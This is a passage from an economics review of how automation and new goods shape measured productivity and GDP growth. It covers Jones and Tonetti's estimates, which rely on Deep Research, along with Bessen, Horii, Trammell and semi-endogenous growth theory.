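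| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Rises for a time, then depends on how fast new tasks appear | Rises, then falls back as new tasks appear, unless capital is cheap enough to do everything |
| Jones and Liu | Rises if AI takes over new tasks, much less if it only improves existing machines | Rises with wider automation, falls with better machines |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Explosive once investment responds | Approaches 100% |

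A few years of faster growth or a rising capital share would fit every row of the table, but wages would be more informative. In Aghion and colleagues' model, wages grow as fast as output once the capital share settles at its new level, no matter how few tasks people still do. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages level off while output keeps rising.

The historical record favours the models in which labour keeps a large share of income, since wages have risen enormously during two centuries of mechanisation. But throughout that time, people could move to tasks that no machine could do at a reasonable price. If AI changes this, the first sign should be in the cost of new kinds of work. As long as firms still have to hire people for that work at rising wages, the remaining human tasks are scarce, and faster automation can raise growth while labour keeps its large share. The mechanism that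 stabilises shares in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model fails if AI does new work cheaply from the start.

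## How much past growth came from automation

The models in the previous section show how automation could produce steady growth, but not how much of actual growth it produced. Jones and Tonetti estimate this for US private business since 1950 and for five industries. Their estimates have changed between drafts. In the newest draft (version 0.4, March 2026), they set σ at 0.3 and warn that the estimates may change again.

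### No gain at the moment of the switch

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, like the clerk and the software in the first section at $3 per form each. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes later, as the machines improve. If the software improves by 3.6 per cent a year and its hourly cost stays the same, a form costs $2.11 after ten years, while a clerk who works no faster would still cost at least $3 per form.

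In Aghion and colleagues' economy, tasks automated during the year accounted for almost half of growth. Firms had to wait for the technology, and their costs fell sharply when it arrived. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that machines improve smoothly, so costs don't drop suddenly when firms switch to them. This assumption suits software or farm machinery that gets a little better every year. It would fail for an AI system that could do a task at a tenth of the usual cost from its first day, because switching to it would itself raise productivity.

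With smooth automation, growth follows

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Human improvement is the yearly rise in what people can do in an hour at the tasks they perform, and machine improvement is the same rise for machines. The baseline is human improvement plus anything that raises productivity across all tasks, such as better products. If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, machines improve by 4.5 per cent and nothing else changes, then with a capital share of 35 per cent, TFP grows by 0.5 + 0.35 × (4.5 − 0.5), or 1.9 per cent a year.

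When σ is below 1, better machines alone would lower the capital share, but automating new tasks keeps it up. Without newly automated tasks, the rapid improvement of machines would contribute less and less to growth.

How much growth to credit to automation depends on how long one counts the gains from a switch to automation. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Companies such as Google and Apple added very little in their first year, but new firms account for nearly all growth if one also counts the later growth of every firm founded since 1900.

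### Working out how fast machines improved

Official statistics don't record how quickly people or machines improve at individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it by first splitting TFP growth into growth in labour-augmenting productivity, which has the same effect on output as adding workers, and growth in capital-augmenting productivity, which has the same effect as adding machines. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, labour-augmenting productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year and capital-augmenting productivity fell by 1.0 per cent a year. Weighted by labour's 65 per cent share of income and capital's 35 per cent, these rates add up to TFP growth of about 1.2 per cent a year.

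Automation can raise labour-augmenting productivity even if people get no better at their tasks, because it concentrates workers on fewer of them. Its contribution to annual productivity growth equals the fraction of labour it frees each year, divided by 1 − σ. The baseline is the rest of that growth.

Nobody has a direct count of the labour that automation frees, so Jones and Tonetti use the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over. They assume that these tasks employ, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks, they then free at least 2 per cent of the workers. This gives an upper limit:

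baseline ≤ growth of labour-augmenting productivity − automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

With an automation rate of 1.7 per cent, the limit for private business is 2.3 − 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or −0.1 per cent a year. By the growth equation, machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti defend their assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and handling objects, but not at long calculations. When tasks are complements, the tasks people do slowly need the most labour, and if the paradox holds, these should be automated first.

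The argument is plausible but incomplete. Cleaning and serving food are easy for people and hard for machines, yet they employ many workers because customers want a lot of both. Jones and Tonetti allow some tasks to matter more than others, but they must assume that a task's importance is unrelated to how good people are at it. If firms have tended to automate tasks with few workers, people may have improved more, and machines less, than the estimates imply. Researchers could test this with employment records by task.

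### Asking a language model about 1950

The automation rate comes from OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants, but keeping the assistants' judgements consistent would have required detailed rules. Instead, they asked Deep Research to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people must in principle be able to do. In the published instructions for carmaking, every task must also have existed in 1950 as well as today.

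They then asked how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, allowing partial answers such as 35 per cent, and took a simple average across tasks. For private business, the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, an average decline of 1.7 per cent a year.

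The other data come from official productivity accounts. "Software" in the table covers the whole publishing industry, which includes software.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Automation rate per year | Baseline, at most | Machine improvement minus human improvement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points |
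| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points |

The baseline is close to zero or negative everywhere except in agriculture and computers. Jones and Tonetti find this less strange than it sounds, because official TFP figures already exclude the gains from better education. They think that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably be little better than a 1950 graduate at writing essays or inverting matrices.

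In the computer industry, the baseline could account for as much as 9.0 of the 12.8 percentage points of annual growth. Improvements in the computers themselves are a more likely source than people becoming 9 per cent better at making them every year, since official statistics count a faster chip as more output. So even in the industry with the fastest automation, most of the growth may have come from better designs.

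The figure for retail is sensitive to small errors because the calculation divides by machines' share of income, which is only 20 per cent there. A mistake of 0.2 points in the baseline would change the estimated gap by a full point.

### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure what new automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti calculate how TFP would have grown if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical rate, but only at the tasks they already did. Their output becomes so cheap that the capital share falls to practically zero by 2023, whereas the actual share rose to 42 per cent. The growth lost each year is

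lost growth = (actual capital share − frozen capital share) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

By 2023 the loss is 0.42 × 3.6, or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Averaged over the whole period, it is at least 1.0 point, or 87 per cent of TFP growth. TFP in 2023 would have been only about 1.12 times its 1950 level, instead of 2.4 times.

The estimate was different earlier in 2026. In their January slides, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5. In a draft from the same month, they put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation would have removed "essentially all" TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

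For individual industries, freezing automation removes less growth:

| Sector | Year of the freeze | Actual capital share at the end | Frozen capital share, at most | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 42% | 0% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 66% | 13% | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 46% | 3% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 52% | 16% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 26% | 2% | 50% |
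| Software | 1987 | 46% | 10% | 50% |

The main reason is the later starting date. A freeze in 1987 leaves only 30 years for the capital share to fall, and all the automation before 1987 stays in place. Agriculture loses little despite its early freeze because its capital share starts high and machines' lead over people is the smallest of the six.

The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly without new tasks to take over. In reality, a smaller market would have given their makers less reason to improve them, making the loss larger. But inventors might also have turned to helping people work better, which would have offset some of the loss. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted and treat the freeze as an accounting device.

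### How far the result depends on the inputs

Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for private business with other values of σ and with half the automation rate:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machine improvement minus human improvement, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
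| TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

Automation still accounts for more than half of TFP growth at σ = 0.1, but this result does not hold if the automation rate is halved. With a gap of 0.1 points and a capital share of at most 42 per cent, the minimum loss supported by the data is about 0.04 points a year, or less than 4 per cent of TFP growth. Because these are minimum estimates, the true contribution could still be much larger, but it could no longer be demonstrated with this method. For software, halving the rate makes the minimum gap negative, so people may even have improved faster than machines.

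The column for σ = 0.5 has a different problem. A loss of 134 per cent means that TFP would have fallen by 0.9 per cent a year without new automation (the baseline). At that rate, everything except the lead of machines over people would have cut productivity almost in half since 1950, which is hard to believe. If σ is 0.5, as Jones assumes in his work with Korinek, the automation rate is probably too high. Lowering it by about a quarter would raise the baseline to zero and bring the gap back to around 3.5 points. Automation could therefore have played a large role even at a somewhat lower rate, provided that σ is higher too.

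The rate could easily be wrong by a large amount. If machines did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 per cent, the rate since 1950 would be half as high. Deep Research had to estimate quantities that nobody measured at the time, such as how much management or sales work firms had automated by 1950. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to find the margin of error, but the March version doesn't yet give one.

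The model's instructions may also push the answer upward. The carmaking instructions include the line "do not neglect tasks that are fully mechanized now," with exterior painting as an example. They also include a request to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture instructions.

A simple average also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If machines did 33 of a list's 100 tasks in 1950 and 81 in 2023, the automation rate is 1.7 per cent a year. Splitting each of the 19 tasks that people still do into two, as one might split "management" into planning and supervision, lowers the rate to 1.1 per cent, even though the economy is the same. The minimum gap between machines and people falls to just over 1 point. The two results are compatible because both give only a minimum, but the longer list supports a much weaker claim.

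The fixed list leaves out work that has appeared since 1950, such as repairing computers or entering data into spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions only as new ways of doing old tasks. They point out that when tasks are complements, adding tasks can easily reduce output, because each new one is another potential bottleneck. A model in which new goods bring new tasks would avoid this problem, but they don't use one because they consider it too complicated.

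Omitting new tasks matters because, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of stable income shares, new work for people offsets automation. If people had gained 27 new tasks for every 100 old ones, machines would do 81 of 127 tasks, or 64 per cent, the share at which the automation rate halves. This is only a rough comparison because Jones and Tonetti's equations don't include new tasks, but 27 new tasks per 100 over 73 years is not implausibly many.

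The 87 per cent estimate is therefore conditional: automation since 1950 accounts for most TFP growth if the language model's shares are about right and σ is near 0.3. The argument that sustaining growth requires automating ever more tasks as machines improve is more robust than the percentage, because it depends on σ being below 1 and not on a particular automation rate.

### Why capital seems to have become less productive

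*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) provides some independent evidence, using official data on 61 US industries and no list of tasks. From 1987 to 2021, wages rose by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of using capital. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, firms should have raised capital per unit of labour by about 0.45 per cent a year in response, but they raised it by 1.7 per cent.

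Taken at face value, these figures mean that capital-augmenting productivity fell by 0.9 per cent a year while labour-augmenting productivity rose by 1.6 per cent. Young's best-fitting statistical model gives similar rates of −1.0 and 1.7 per cent. For neither to fall, the elasticity would have to exceed 1.38, but most published estimates are well below 1. Errors in measuring output are also an unlikely explanation, because at an elasticity of 0.5, true TFP growth from 2004 to 2021 would have to be 1.2 per cent a year instead of the recorded 0.3.

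Automation is a better explanation for the decline in capital-augmenting productivity than worsening machines. It spreads capital over more tasks, while machines hardly got worse during those decades. Jones and Tonetti find the same decline in private business, retail and software. Capital-augmenting productivity rose in agriculture and computers, which can happen when machines or products improve quickly enough to outweigh the effect of spreading capital over more tasks.

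Young also estimates how much these task shifts added to TFP growth. In the best-fitting model, capital and labour productivity move along a trade-off, as they would when machines take over tasks from people, and the trade-off itself improves over time. Movements along the trade-off explain at most a sixth of TFP growth, or perhaps a third under different statistical assumptions. In the model that fits second best, such movements can explain nearly all of it.

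Even the figure of a sixth is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's 87 per cent, because they attribute the gain to machines' later improvement rather than to the switch itself, and Young would count that as an improvement in the trade-off. Evidence on whether machines or people were improving would test their account, but Young's best-fitting model doesn't establish which. It is compatible with capital improving by 1.1 per cent a year and labour not at all, or with labour improving by 0.9 per cent and capital not at all. Even 1.1 per cent is far below the 3.6 per cent that Jones and Tonetti report, although Young's data cover a shorter period with slower TFP growth.

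The two studies also differ on recent years. Young finds that the decline in capital productivity stopped or slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and suggests that firms had become slower to reorganise production. Deep Research's answers show no comparable break, implying an automation rate of 1.9 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 per cent from 2000 to 2023. Either Deep Research missed a slowdown, or automation continued and something else, such as faster improvement in existing machines, kept measured capital productivity from falling.

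## How new goods keep measured growth constant

People buy things that did not exist in 1950, and a steady arrival of such goods can keep measured growth constant even if buyers eventually get enough of each one. Jones and Tonetti instead treat every invention since 1950 as a new way of doing an old task.

In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell said that a typical good's share of spending rises and then falls. A new good is expensive and few people buy it, so its share is tiny. As the price falls, purchases rise faster than the price drops, and the share grows. Once nearly everyone has as much as they want, further price cuts add few sales, and the share shrinks.

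A good adds much to GDP growth only while its share of spending and its growth rate are both substantial, usually in mid-life. A new gadget that accounts for 0.1 per cent of spending and doubles every year adds 0.1 percentage points to growth. An old good that accounts for 5 per cent of spending but has stopped growing adds nothing. A mid-life good with the same 5 per cent share that grows by 20 per cent a year adds 1 percentage point.

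### Cloth, steel and cars

The best long-run evidence for this life cycle comes from employment. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, studied American textiles, steel and cars. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as many workers.

Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but demand stopped keeping pace. Mills that wove cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. Employment in car making rose and fell in the same way, peaking almost a century after employment in textiles.

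Here, an industry's share of employment is a reasonable stand-in for its share of spending. In Bessen's model, competition keeps prices equal to labour costs, so an industry's sales equal its wage bill and the two shares rise and fall together. The match is looser in reality because some sales revenue pays for machines and materials.

Bessen explains the hump by the many uses people have for a good. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, while curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. Suppose a household could use 100 yards of cloth, and the value of these uses is spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. It buys cloth for every use worth more than the price:

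| Price per yard | Yards bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10 | $90 |
| $7 | 30 | $210 |
| $5 | 50 | $250 |
| $3 | 70 | $210 |
| $1 | 90 | $90 |

Cutting the price from $9 to $7 triples purchases, but cutting it from $3 to $1, a much larger percentage drop, raises them by less than a third. Bessen proves that demand also switches from elastic to inelastic for several other common distributions of values, so the hump does not depend on unusual tastes.

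Bessen doubts that rising income was the main cause of this pattern, as earlier theories held. In those theories, people fill one need and move on to the next as they grow richer. Between 1810 and 2011, US income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell to roughly a thousandth of its starting level. The timing also fits inventions better than income. Cloth consumption took off after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913.

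If Bessen is right, nothing guarantees that a new good will be ready when demand for the old ones is satisfied. Steady growth would then depend on a steady supply of inventions. His evidence covers only manufacturing, however, and some old services, such as health care and education, have kept large shares of spending.

### Exponential GDP from a constant flow of goods

In a simple example, an economy produces a fixed set of goods in unchanging amounts and gains one new good every ten years. For a decade, the new good holds 10 per cent of spending while its quantity grows by 50 per cent a year and its price falls by a third each year. Once everybody has enough of it, its quantity stops growing and its share shrinks as the price keeps falling, but by then the next good has arrived.

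Since 10 per cent of 50 per cent is 5 per cent, GDP grows by 5 per cent a year. It is 11.5 times as high after five new goods and about 130 times as high after ten. Yet no good grows for longer than a decade, and the number of goods rises by only one every ten years. (The Fisher index used for American GDP would give 4.2 per cent a year, or an eightfold rise after five goods, because it averages over old and new prices. The growth rate is lower but just as constant.)

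If GDP starts at 100, the first good adds 63 and the fifth adds more than 440. People spend a tenth of their budget on each, but total real spending is much larger by the time the fifth arrives. The exponential curve therefore depends on people spending a tenth of their budget on each new invention, however much they already have. If they spent a smaller share on later inventions, growth would slow.

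GDP growth would roughly double if each good went through its whole expansion in five years instead of ten and its successor arrived correspondingly sooner. But if inventors introduced two goods at a time, each taking only 5 per cent of spending, growth would stay the same.

### Horii's three conditions

Most theories of long-run growth explain exponential GDP by something else that grows exponentially, such as the quantity, quality or variety of goods. This usually requires an exact assumption about research, for instance that researchers become more productive in precise proportion to the knowledge already accumulated. Horii avoids this assumption. In his theory, measured GDP can grow at a constant rate under three conditions:

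- New goods keep arriving, and a constant number per year is enough.
- Each good becomes cheaper relative to newer goods as it ages, after adjusting for quality.
- Very old goods take only a limited share of spending.

One of his examples is an economy that makes only medicines. A new drug appears every period at a price of 2, and its price falls to 1 in the next period. People need one unit in each of these two periods, and then the disease is gone and production stops. The economy therefore always makes two units, one of the newest drug and one of its predecessor.

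At today's prices, today's output is worth 2 + 1 = 3. The previous period's output consisted of a drug that now costs 1 and a drug that has since disappeared, which Horii also values at 1, for a total of 2. Measured growth is therefore 50 per cent, and it will be 50 per cent in every later period. This growth is real, because each drug eliminates another disease, but the GDP index is the only thing in this economy that grows exponentially.

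In Horii's full model, some people invent new goods and others produce existing ones. Productivity in making a good rises fastest when the good is new, then more and more slowly. GDP growth in the long run is

g = β × (ψ − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

where β is productivity growth for the newest goods and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which shows how strongly purchases respond to a lower price. The number ψ measures how much past improvements in a good help with further ones. At ψ = 1 productivity would grow exponentially, but Horii needs only a value between ε and 1. If ψ is below ε, old goods keep so much of people's spending that growth falls to zero.

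In a numerical example, Horii sets β to 4 per cent, ψ to 0.9 and ε to 0.8, which gives growth of 2 per cent a year. These values also imply that half of all spending goes to goods more than 250 years old, which is hard to believe even though Horii counts all products based on the same technology as one good. With ψ at 0.5 and ε close to zero, growth is still 2 per cent and the age falls to about 50 years. The theory can therefore produce realistic growth, but Horii has not fitted it to data on actual goods.

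More inventions don't permanently raise growth in this model either. If research becomes 10 per cent more productive, the economy eventually introduces 10 per cent more goods per year. GDP growth rises for a while, then returns to its old rate because the stock of existing goods is also 10 per cent larger than it would have been.

Horii also considers obsolescence, meaning that people lose interest in a good as it ages. This moves spending toward newer goods, whose productivity is rising faster, and so increases measured growth. The effect is the same whether the newer goods are better or advertising merely makes them seem better.

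*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) offers a more conventional explanation of how new products sustain growth. Engineers improved film cameras until few improvements were left, and then digital cameras made new improvements possible. In the model, every product line eventually runs out of improvements, but new lines keep average quality growing at a constant rate. When the model is matched to US business data, a drop in population growth from 1 per cent to zero lowers growth only from 2 to 1.78 per cent a year.

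Their result requires each new product to start at a quality proportional to the current average, so that starting quality rises exponentially. Without this assumption, quality growth would stall. Horii doesn't need it because buyers in his model move their spending to new goods. Researchers could test the two theories against each other with data on the quality of new products when they first appear.

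### Explosive technology with ordinary GDP growth

In Horii's model, progress on each good slows as the good ages. Trammell shows that GDP growth can also stay steady or even fall when progress on individual goods speeds up enormously.

Trammell's simpler model, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), has two goods. Each doubling of the quantity of good 1 adds the same amount to people's well-being, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Every unit of good 2 is worth the same. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2 per cent a year. In year 0, a technological advance fully automates production and makes good 2 possible.

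| Period | Good 1 | Good 2 | GDP growth per year | GDP growth if good 2 did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Grows by 2% a year | Does not exist | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0–14 | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | Grows by 100% a year | Stays at 66 units | 1.5% | 100% |

For 14 years, productivity rises by 30 per cent a year for both goods, and people use all of the extra capacity to make good 2. After that, productivity keeps rising only for good 1. Good 1 now accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending, and this share stays constant because its price halves each time its quantity doubles. GDP growth is therefore 100 ÷ 67, or 1.5 per cent a year, which is lower than before automation.

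People are still far better off than they would be without good 2, since they could have spent all their money on good 1 and chose not to. A statistician who looked only at GDP growth after year 14 would conclude that full automation had achieved nothing, even though the output of one good was doubling every year and people had 66 units of another that did not exist before.

In a second model, Trammell lets the productivity of every good become infinite, one good after another. He compares this to books. Anyone can now download *The Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on newer books that are still scarce. The model resembles a 2023 model by the economist Ezra Oberfield. Economists call this type of model "flying geese" because goods follow one another in a line.

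People can get only so much well-being from any single good. They take as much as they want of the goods that are free and don't buy the ones that are very expensive, so all their spending goes to the goods in between. As time passes, some of these goods become free and some of the expensive ones become cheap enough to buy, but the pattern of spending stays the same.

The growth rate in this model depends on how long people buy a good before it becomes free. If that takes 200 years, GDP grows by 2 per cent a year:

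| Years until the good is free | Share of spending | Average growth of quantity per year | Added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150–200 | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5 points |
| 100–150 | 29% | 1.7% | 0.5 points |
| 50–100 | 36% | 1.4% | 0.5 points |
| 0–50 | 24% | 2.1% | 0.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2% |

A good's quantity grows explosively only at the end of its life cycle, by about 20 per cent a year on average in the last two years before the good becomes free. All the goods at this stage together account for only 0.1 per cent of spending. Mid-life goods have the largest share of spending, as in the simple life cycle, but they don't dominate growth because their quantities grow the slowest.

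Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth stopped being the main source of economic growth. If so, we can't tell from a constant 2 per cent trend whether progress on individual goods is slowing down, as in Horii's model, or accelerating without limit. A general speed-up would still raise GDP growth. If every good went from first sale to free in 100 years instead of 200, GDP would grow by 4 per cent a year.

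### Why the order of inventions matters

These results arise because people's preferences are not homothetic, so they divide their budgets differently as they get richer. When the benefit from each good has a ceiling, variety matters more to the rich than to the poor. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between one unit of a single good and tiny amounts of two goods. A poor person prefers the full unit. But if both options become a million times larger, the person has more than enough of either good and prefers to have both.

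Without homothetic preferences, real GDP depends on the path an economy takes as well as on where it starts and ends. This effect can be large in the two-good model. Suppose people start with one unit of good 1 and none of good 2. If good 1 simply becomes 100 times as abundant, GDP rises 100-fold.

Now suppose the economy takes an indirect path. Good 2 appears first and rises to 66 units, which makes GDP 67 times as high. Then good 1 becomes 100 times as abundant, but GDP rises by only 7 per cent because good 1's share is one sixty-seventh. Finally, good 2 disappears, and GDP falls by a factor of 67. People end up with 100 units of good 1 and none of good 2, as on the direct path. Yet GDP is only 7 per cent higher than at the start, even if statisticians track every price and quantity continuously.

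In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagined an American economy identical to ours in 1950 and 2025, but with the iPhone coming out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that for any amount of real GDP growth, some ordering of events between those endpoints could produce it, unless everyone had the same unchanging, homothetic preferences.

A related problem is chain drift, in which all prices and quantities return to their starting values but the chained index does not. Suppose a fad raises a good's share of spending from 1 to 10 per cent by driving up its price. Producers then double their output, which raises GDP by about 7 per cent. When the fad ends, the price falls back and the share returns to 1 per cent. Producers then halve their output, which lowers GDP by only 0.7 per cent.

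After the fad, everything is as it was before, but measured GDP is about 6 per cent higher. Ten such fads would raise it by 87 per cent. The drift can also go the other way, if output rises when the good is unpopular and falls when it is popular. Drift is mainly a problem for goods whose prices and quantities swing back and forth. It is less of a problem for goods such as computers, which have been getting cheaper and more plentiful for decades.

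Path dependence also explains Trammell's view that the better of two possible futures may have slower GDP growth. Suppose inventors can introduce a series of goods, and the long-run growth rate is 5 per cent with one good, 2.5 per cent with two and 1.67 per cent with three. Each additional good makes people better off but slows GDP growth. This problem would not show up in historical data, because richer countries at any given time still have more of the existing goods, and living standards still rise over the decades.

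Some new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than most older products. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still reduce growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more goods, and producers who learn by doing may improve slowly while they make only small quantities. Both are plausible, but whether they outweigh the fast growth of goods like semiconductors is an empirical question.

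### Is this just the Baumol effect?

In a comment on Trammell's two-good model, Jess Riedel describes it as basically the Baumol effect. In Riedel's version, both goods are available from the start, and productivity grows more slowly for good 2. People ignore good 2 until they have enough of good 1. Then their spending shifts to good 2, and GDP growth falls toward good 2's slower rate. The slowdown comes from people's preferences and would happen with or without automation.

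Riedel concludes that past growth is a reasonable guide to the effects of AI, because there is little reason to expect spending to shift just as AI arrives. Rapid technical progress should then bring rapid GDP growth, as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

Trammell agrees that the effect of new goods is closely related to Baumol's but still distinguishes the two. Economists usually invoke Baumol to argue that AI will leave some existing tasks to people, and that these tasks will hold back growth. In Trammell's model, machines do everything, and a new good still holds back growth. The advances that automate production may also make the new good possible, in which case its timing is not a coincidence.

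Riedel is right about the mechanism, since in both versions spending moves to a good whose output grows slowly. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because economists can look for existing services that AI will struggle to improve, while nobody can measure how fast the output of a good that doesn't exist yet will grow.

Trammell himself doesn't consider new goods a strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. He told Epoch AI that it would be odd if new goods kept growth near today's rate indefinitely. He finds it more plausible that measured growth could stay fairly low for some time while the world was already changing dramatically.

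### Growth in money and growth in well-being

Horii partly defends GDP by comparing it with a money measure of welfare, which is the extra money people would need to be as well off as they are now if they faced the old prices and could buy only the old goods. In his main model, the growth rate of this measure from one moment to the next is proportional to that of GDP, but somewhat higher. The gap arises because GDP values the first units of a new good at their launch price, though some buyers would have paid more.

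Over long periods, the two measures diverge. In Horii's illustration, with the values that give 2 per cent growth, the money measure becomes infinite in less than 200 years. By then, no amount of spending on the old goods could make up for the lack of new ones. Trammell and Jones mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

Horii's defence also depends on why people move to newer goods. If they move only because they value newness, well-being stays constant in his model while both GDP and the money measure keep growing. Even in his main model, he compares points along a single path, so his result doesn't answer Trammell's objection about comparing different possible futures.

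Trammell and Jones propose to measure well-being without a price index at all. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much extra pay people demand for riskier jobs. If a worker accepts $1,000 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $10 million. This value reflects everything that makes life worth living, new goods included. It also depends on how much people value an extra dollar, so Trammell and Jones correct for that:

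growth of well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

The rate of time preference measures how much people discount the future. According to the paper's slides, the three terms for the United States from 1940 to 2024 are 6.0, 1 and 4.7 per cent, which implies that lifetime well-being grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or roughly sevenfold over the period. A conventional calculation, which applies a fixed formula for well-being to consumption growth, gives only about a doubling.

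The method is promising in principle but too sensitive to replace GDP. In the same calculation, well-being rises by 10.1 per cent a year in the 1940s and falls by 0.5 per cent a year after 1980. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that using an interest rate 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt would turn the gain in well-being since 1940 into a loss of more than half.

### The missing measurement

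No study has measured how much growth comes from goods passing through this life cycle. When Epoch AI asked Trammell whether anyone had quantified the hump, he could cite only Bessen's work and suggested more case studies. A proper test would track the prices and quantities of many goods from their first sale until they are old products. This would be difficult because statisticians often put new products in existing categories, so a new good looks like growth in an old one.

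Horii extends his theory to several sectors with constant shares of spending, so the life cycle doesn't have to apply to the whole economy. If goods with a life cycle make up 40 per cent of spending and their sector grows by 4 per cent a year, they add 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth. If they make up only 10 per cent, they add 0.4 points, and most of the 2 per cent trend would need another explanation.

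## What the long historical record does and does not predict

US income per person has followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart since 1870. But 150 years is a short part of economic history, and a curve that fits one period well can still be wrong about the next. Economists have fitted three kinds of curve to different parts of the record:

| Curve | What stays the same | Where it fits well | What it implies for the future |
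|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The percentage growth rate | US income per person since 1870 | Income doubles about every 35 years |
| Additive | The amount added each year | US TFP since the 1930s | Percentage growth falls toward zero |
| Hyperbolic | The link between size and growth, with larger economies growing faster | World output since 10,000 BCE | Output becomes infinite around the middle of this century |

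Choosing between the three curves requires asking what produced the growth. A single equation for how people find new ideas can generate all three, depending on what happens to research effort.

### Steady growth from rising research effort

The equation comes from semi-endogenous growth theory:

new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, and A is the stock of existing ideas, which economists measure by productivity. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The number φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped medical researchers, and negative if each discovery makes the next one harder.

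Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, R^λ × A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate, unless research effort rises. It stays constant if

growth of ideas = λ × growth of research effort ÷ (1 − φ)

On this theory, the line is straight because growth in the number of people looking for ideas offsets the increasing difficulty of finding them. Steady automation could also produce the steady growth rate, and the two explanations are compatible if automation is among the things researchers invent.

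Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to their summary, quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, research productivity for the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years, or grow by 5.3 per cent a year, just to keep growth constant.

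Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that these estimates correspond to a φ of about −2.1. With λ at 1, the formula gives 5.3 ÷ 3.1, or growth of 1.7 per cent a year.

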